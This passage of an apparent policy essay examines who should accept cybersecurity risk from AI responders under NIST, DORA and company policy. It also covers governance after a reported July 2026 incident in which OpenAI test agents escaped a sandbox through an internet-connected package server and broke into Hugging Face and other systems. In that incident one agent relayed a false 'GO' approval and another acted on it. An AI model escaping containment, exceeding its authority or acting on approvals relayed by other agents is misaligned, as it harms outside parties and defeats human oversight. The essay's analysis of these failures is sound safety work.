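A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, finding that the charges relied on "hindsight and speculation". The remaining claims concerned a security statement on the company's website. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* argues that the SEC would have struggled to prove that the statement deceived investors. Brown hadn't drafted it, and SolarWinds had published it for customers nearly a year before going public.

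On 20 November 2025, the SEC agreed to drop the case permanently. *SEC Dismisses SolarWinds Lawsuit* (Reynolds, Ravi and Ringrose, 2025) notes that nobody admitted wrongdoing. Brown kept his job throughout, but he spent two years defending himself. The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion, so it doesn't rule out similar cases against other people.

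In October 2022, a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing proceedings of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and of misprision of felony, which means concealing a serious crime. Hackers had stolen data on millions of Uber users in 2016, while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for honest security researchers and had them sign non-disclosure agreements (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*).

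He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in an opinion by Judge McKeown (2025) and later refused to rehear the case. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, according to its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June, so the convictions stand.

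The cases could still discourage people from keeping honest records. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes an industry fear that CISOs would stop documenting weaknesses in case the SEC used the records against them. That fear is understandable, since an internal warning can show what a company knew, but Sullivan's conviction suggests that hiding an incident is much more dangerous than recording one. A signed risk acceptance also shows who made the decision and what they knew, which protects a CISO who advised against it.

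Two cases are too few to predict how a court would treat an executive who knowingly accepted an unreasonable risk. In the EU, NIS2 and DORA both provide for action against members of management bodies under national law, so directors may be more exposed there than the CISO.

### One decision under three sets of rules

Suppose an organisation wants an AI responder to disable up to five ordinary staff accounts an hour between 22:00 and 06:00 without waiting for approval. If a faulty signal triggered it all night and nobody answered the pages, it could lock out 40 people. At the earlier illustrative cost of $2,000 each, that comes to $80,000. The person who signs the risk acceptance should see this figure along with the risk of missed attacks.

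**A US agency.** A responder that protects many systems would probably be a common control, NIST's term for a safeguard that several systems share. The authorizing official for that control, perhaps the agency's chief information officer, would sign. Under CA-6, before each system starts operating, its authorizing official must also accept the common controls it relies on. The chief financial officer, as authorizing official for the payments system, could therefore refuse to let the responder cover the accounts that release payments.

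If the payments system is already running, its authorizing official decides whether adding an AI responder is a significant enough change to need a new authorization. NIST has no specific test for this. I would treat the change as significant, because the responder can stop people from doing their work as well as observe them.

Under DORA, an EU bank's management body approves the bank's ICT risk framework and its tolerance for risk, but doesn't have to sign for this tool. If the possible loss exceeds the tolerance, acceptance must come from the person the bank's policy makes responsible for such risks, with a recorded reason and a yearly review. That might be the chief operating officer, with advice from the CISO and a check by the bank's independent risk function. If $80,000 is within the tolerance, the EU rules don't name a signatory, so the bank's policy has to. NIS2's Article 20 adds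 little here because DORA takes its place for banks.

No general law specifies who must accept residual risk at a private company outside regulated sectors. If the company follows ISO/IEC 27001, the risk owner does. Otherwise, the decision belongs to whoever has that authority under company policy, and ultimately to the chief executive or the board. The chief operating officer would be a sensible choice because the responder's mistakes overnight could affect every department. The finance director should still decide whether the responder may disable the accounts needed for the 07:00 payments.

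In all three organisations, the signature covers a class of future actions. When the responder locks an account at 02:00, it uses authority that a person has already granted. The signed decision should therefore include the limits on the responder as conditions, so that raising the cap from five accounts to 50 needs a new signature.

The same should apply to less visible settings. If a missed compromise costs $200,000, as assumed earlier, closing alerts with less than a 0.01% chance of being an attack carries an expected loss of at most $20 per alert. If an engineer raises that threshold to 0.1%, the maximum rises to $200. None of the texts in the table expressly treats such a change as a risk acceptance. A company can close this gap itself by listing the settings that only the risk owner may change.

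### When an outside provider runs the tool

An outside provider can operate the responder, but the customer still has to accept the risk to its own work. NIST calls this separate decision an authorization to use. The provider's system first needs a valid authorization from a federal body, which can come through FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. The customer agency's authorizing official then reviews the provider's package and accepts the risk of using the service with the agency's information.

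The official has to consider how old the provider's assessment is and whether the agency's systems differ from those in the assessment. If information or safeguards are missing, the agency can ask for them or add safeguards of its own. An authorization to use doesn't need an expiry date, so the agency relies on the provider to report significant changes. NIST doesn't specify whether a new version of an AI model counts as a significant change. A new model can greatly change how many attacks a tool misses, as the ALERT-BENCH tests showed, so the contract should require the provider to tell the agency about every model change and let it test the new version first.

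Under DORA, a bank likewise remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys ICT services. A managed security provider may also have to accept residual risks under Regulation 2024/2690. The two may then each have to sign for the same tool, the provider for risks to its service and the bank for risks to its operations. Neither acceptance replaces the other, and a risk such as a faulty update at the provider belongs in both records.

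Private companies have to settle most of these questions by contract. The contract should name who may change the AI responder's limits, who can switch it off at night and who pays for wrong lockouts. Compensation can shift some of the cost to the provider, but it doesn't prevent the disruption, such as a missed payment run when the finance department is locked out.

The customer may also have to decide without the most important figures, such as the rate of wrong lockouts. It could first run the tool for a few months with permission only to recommend lockouts, and count how many an analyst would have reversed. If the provider doesn't allow a trial, the risk owner can limit the tool to a few accounts or refuse to sign.

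## Should an AI system ever accept risk, and who should accept risk that falls on others?

An AI system can judge a risk, sometimes better than a hurried official can, but a person should decide whether to take it and answer for the result. When the loss would fall on outsiders, even a senior executive's approval isn't enough, because nobody at the company has the authority to accept the risk for them. Hugging Face was such an outsider in July 2026. AI developers have since added safety reviews and outside assessors, but the assessors' announced job is to investigate and report, not to approve tests.

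### Why acceptance needs someone who can answer for it

When the finance director signs for the old accounting program, she predicts that it will probably be safe and agrees to answer for it if a thief gets in with a stolen password. The company can ask her why she signed, withdraw her authority or dismiss her. Knowing this beforehand gives her a reason to read the file.

A company can switch off an AI system that made a bad decision, but it can't sue the system or recover money from it. If it sues the vendor, the vendor is answering for the risk. People may also use the system as an excuse. In an article on military AI, the University of Oxford warns of "accountability gaps" when people can blame outcomes on the AI, and a SOC manager could likewise blame the AI for a wrong lockout.

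A good reply is that accountability looks like a poor reason to put up with more breaches. Suppose an official has 30 authorization packages to sign in a week and reads only the summaries. If she approves 10% of the systems she ought to refuse, and an AI would approve 4%, relying on her judgement lets through two and a half times as many bad systems. Her standards may also vary over the week, while an AI can apply the same test to every package. These figures are invented, but a gap of this kind is plausible, since Amazon's agent missed about 3% of attacks in its test, against a rough estimate of 10% to 15% for analysts.

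The point about lawsuits is also weaker than it seems, because companies pay for most losses, not individual employees. A company could let an AI system sign off on risks and pay for the system's mistakes, so victims could still sue the company. But someone would first have to decide which risks the system may sign off on and how large they may be, and that person would be accepting all those risks in advance.

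Consistency also has a drawback, because a model used by 500 companies may underrate a risk at all of them, while an official who makes the same mistake does so for one agency. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, gives such repeated errors as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement. It adds that Claude often lacks context, can't always check a claim or consult a colleague, and may be the target of deliberate deception. An AI that reviews exception requests has all of these problems.

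### Judging a risk and having authority to impose it

Greater accuracy helps establish how likely a loss is, but not who should bear it. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that an exception has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, or $10,000 a year on average, and that it saves the finance department $30,000. If the department would bear the loss, its director can sensibly accept the risk. If customers would bear it, she would be risking their money, and a better estimate doesn't give her or the AI the right to do that.

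The AI's accuracy is still a good reason to make officials use it. A company could require a written explanation from anyone who accepts a risk that the AI rates as too high. It could also let the AI refuse risks but not accept them. A wrong refusal causes some delay until a person overrules it, but the company may not discover a wrong acceptance until after a breach.

OpenAI is moving in this direction for its own research. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases as the company's eventual goal, while its new rules are to specify who may approve a restart. This arrangement suits a research run, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and computing power. It suits the payments service account less well, because stopping payments imposes a loss on suppliers, so somebody needs authority to approve the stop as well as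 the restart.

### A threshold accepts its errors in advance

Whoever approves a 4% threshold for automatic lockouts accepts the wrong lockouts and missed attacks that will result, so the approval should include the expected number of each.

Take a SOC with 100 alerts a day, one in 1,000 of them from an attack. If the responder locks an account whenever AIDA would escalate the alert, and AIDA performs as it did in its test, the approval could include these figures, using the earlier illustrative costs:

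| Expected in a year | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained early | 35 | Prevents about $1.8 million of damage |
| Attacks missed | 1 | Up to $200,000 if nobody notices |
| Wrong lockouts | 430, with a plausible range of 220 to 750 | Costs about $860,000, with a range of $440,000 to $1.5 million |

The range is wide because AIDA raised only 12 false alarms in the test, which is too few to measure the rate precisely. It would be even wider if the SOC's alerts differed from those in the test.

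An executive who would readily sign off on "a low risk of wrongful lockout" might hesitate over 430 wrongful lockouts a year, more than one a day. She should also see who they would affect, since employees who travel a lot may be locked out every month and others never. She can also use the number as a limit. If the responder has already made 500 wrongful lockouts by the end of June, it has exceeded the risk she accepted, and she should decide again whether to accept it. An expected number would be a useful addition to the residual-risk column of Zeltser's matrix.

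### Automated security authorization

The US Defense Department has tried to automate much of the work that leads to an authorization. In 2025 it started Software Fast Track, a programme for approving software more quickly. Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, said that AI tools would review vendors' security data and that software meeting the requirements would get a provisional authorization. That September, the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation and continuous monitoring and less on periodic paperwork.

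Under NIST's framework, the authorizing official still accepts the risk and signs the decision, however much of the earlier work software does. But if a product can get a provisional authorization without anybody reading its file, an official effectively accepts the risk by approving the pass mark. If the tools review 1,000 products a year and wrongly pass 1% of them, that official has accepted ten unsafe products without knowing which ones. This may be reasonable in exchange for faster approval, as long as the official knows how many unsafe products to expect.

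### Approvals passed along a chain of agents

During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent wanted to run unauthorised code on the company's systems but reasoned that its task did not cover a real outside company, and paused. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then wrote "GO" on the agents' message board and set a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

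OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and in July some agents refused to take part. But training may not be enough when many agents read the same message. If 300 independent agents read a false approval and each has a 1% chance of accepting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will.

The same thing could happen in an ordinary office. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, other agents come to rely on a purchasing agent's output and implicitly trust its actions, even after an attacker has gained control of its privileges.

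Anthropic's constitution for Claude has several rules that bear on relayed approvals. When Claude directs other copies of itself, called subagents, it should treat their output as information, not instructions. If a user's message includes text that claims to come from the operator, the company that has deployed Claude, and Claude can't verify this, it should be wary of giving the text more than a user's level of trust. An operator can't give users more authority than the operator has. So an agent without authority to approve a lockout can't approve one by relaying "the incident lead has agreed". The message is at most a report of an approval, and Claude still has to check it.

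The rules give less protection against errors that pass from a Claude instance down to the subagents it directs. The instance counts as their operator or user, so they will usually do as it asks, even if its instructions rely on a false approval that it believed.

Anthropic also wants Claude to be more careful with instructions that loosen its limits than with those that tighten them. Claude can therefore act on a relayed instruction to stop with less checking than it would give a relayed instruction to proceed. This is a sensible default in most work, but in a security operations center a false instruction to stop could leave an attacker with access to an account, so an AI responder should verify both.

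Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document intends, so the policy check outside the model should also look up the approval in the system where the incident lead gave it and confirm that the approval covers this action on this account.

### Risk that falls on people who did not agree to it

Some people affected by an AI system have more say than others. The finance employee can complain to a manager who can change the lockout rule. A supplier whose payment arrives late has a contract and perhaps a right to interest. A patient whose doctor loses access to the records has no practical say. Neither did Hugging Face, which didn't know that OpenAI's test existed.

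A company can't get consent from everyone it exposes to risk when it sends out a lorry or connects a server to the internet. Society generally allows this if the company takes reasonable care, warns people who are in danger and pays for the harm it causes. An AI responder can meet similar conditions. Staff need a number they can call at 02:00 to get an account restored, and suppliers should know beforehand that a lockout could delay a payment. The department that benefits from the responder could also pay for its mistakes, which would give the department a reason to help reduce them.

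Tests of powerful AI models are a harder case, because the possible harm is larger and the people at risk are difficult to identify. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the intrusion to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. US aviation rules allow flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The nearest equivalent for a hacking test is a network with no route to the internet. OpenAI meant to isolate its July test, but the server that supplied the agents' software packages had internet access, and the agents got out through it.

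### Who accepted the risk of the July evaluation?

OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous security tasks so that it could measure the models' full ability. This was a sound reason, since the results help OpenAI choose safeguards for release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). But it doesn't justify the absence of every safeguard. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, did not run on the test either, though a monitor that only alerts staff would probably not have lowered the models' scores.

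After the incident, OpenAI found that the missing safeguards, its usual ChatGPT software and instructions, could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation by a factor of more than 100. Anyone asked to accept the risk would have wanted to know this beforehand.

An approver could also have asked what agents would do with tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Such tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board during the intrusion. OpenAI writes that agents rarely gave up, and that some took increasingly risky steps as they spent more effort.

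The public record shows that on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run need not stop, but not who accepted the risk of running the test this way. OpenAI doesn't name an approver in its August post, and *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* (2026) criticises the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI writes that its network controls "balanced security and utility", without saying who made that trade-off.

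OpenAI's written rules at the time don't settle the question either. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. These safeguards are for deployment, although the most dangerous class of model also needs safeguards during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers models that outsiders can use, and internal ones only in some cases. The research model behind most of the intrusion was never meant for release, so the decision may have fallen to the people who ran the test, who also had the most use for its results.

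A senior executive could have accepted the risk to OpenAI's own systems, but nobody at OpenAI could accept it for Hugging Face or the other outsiders whose systems the agents entered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also entered an account at another, unnamed service and the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

### How AI developers assign the decision now

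OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them, so it isn't clear which decisions must go to either body. A review between stages also wouldn't have stopped the July test, because the main model was still in research. During research, OpenAI now relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

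OpenAI's board committee has real power over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the company's restructuring, writes that the committee can require safeguards up to and including a halt. The group quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in court that it had "sort of formally requested a delay" on two occasions. Both requests concerned releases, not internal tests.

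The rules may soon change again, as the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The article also reports that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations, so the question of who approves such tests extends beyond OpenAI.

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy left the decision to proceed to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Anthropic's constitution for Claude guides the model's behaviour, not the company's approvals, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

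Both companies have also brought in outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine areas including training data, monitoring and the models' internal workings. Under Apollo's terms, as set out in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable.

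Another condition matters more for establishing who accepted a risk. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. If an employee told Apollo who had approved a test without monitors, and no document recorded this, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

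Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic in giving evaluators the access that employees have. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six METR staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

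### Should outsiders have to approve dangerous tests?

The main argument for outside approval is that the developer gets the benefit of a test while strangers bear part of the risk. A safety case written and judged inside one company doesn't solve this problem, however careful. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article about Claude's constitution, argues that a thorough company document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

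Outside authorities may not hear of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. California has gone to court. According to ITPro, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, and that the company put growth ahead of safety. Lawsuits usually come too late to prevent the bad decisions they can punish.

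The case against requiring outside approval is that these tests are themselves a safety measure. If approval takes three weeks and a developer has a new version to test every week, the developer will either test old versions or skip tests. An outside body would also need staff who understand the models, and it would hold secrets that attackers want. A permit could even weaken accountability if the developer could later cite it as proof of having taken enough care. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so a rule for a few large developers would leave out a growing share of the risk.

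An outsider who reviewed the plans in June might well have approved them and so not prevented the July intrusion, because OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. But a reviewer could also have asked why the monitors were off, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm in time. Someone outside the research team with the power to stop the run could have made a difference on 27 June.

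Outside approval therefore seems most useful when it covers a whole class of dangerous tests, much as a risk owner approves a class of lockouts. It could require live monitoring, no internet access and an independent person who can stop the run. Developers could then start each test without waiting, and would need new approval only to depart from those conditions.

Governments could instead make developers pay for any harm their tests cause, whether or not they were careless. This wouldn't delay anything, and it would give developers a strong reason to take other people's losses into account. But victims can only claim from a company they can identify. Hugging Face and OpenAI did not realise they were investigating the same incident until a week after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face, and it might have taken much longer if the agents had hidden their activity. Liability would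 work much better if developers also had to keep logs of their tests and report escapes promptly.
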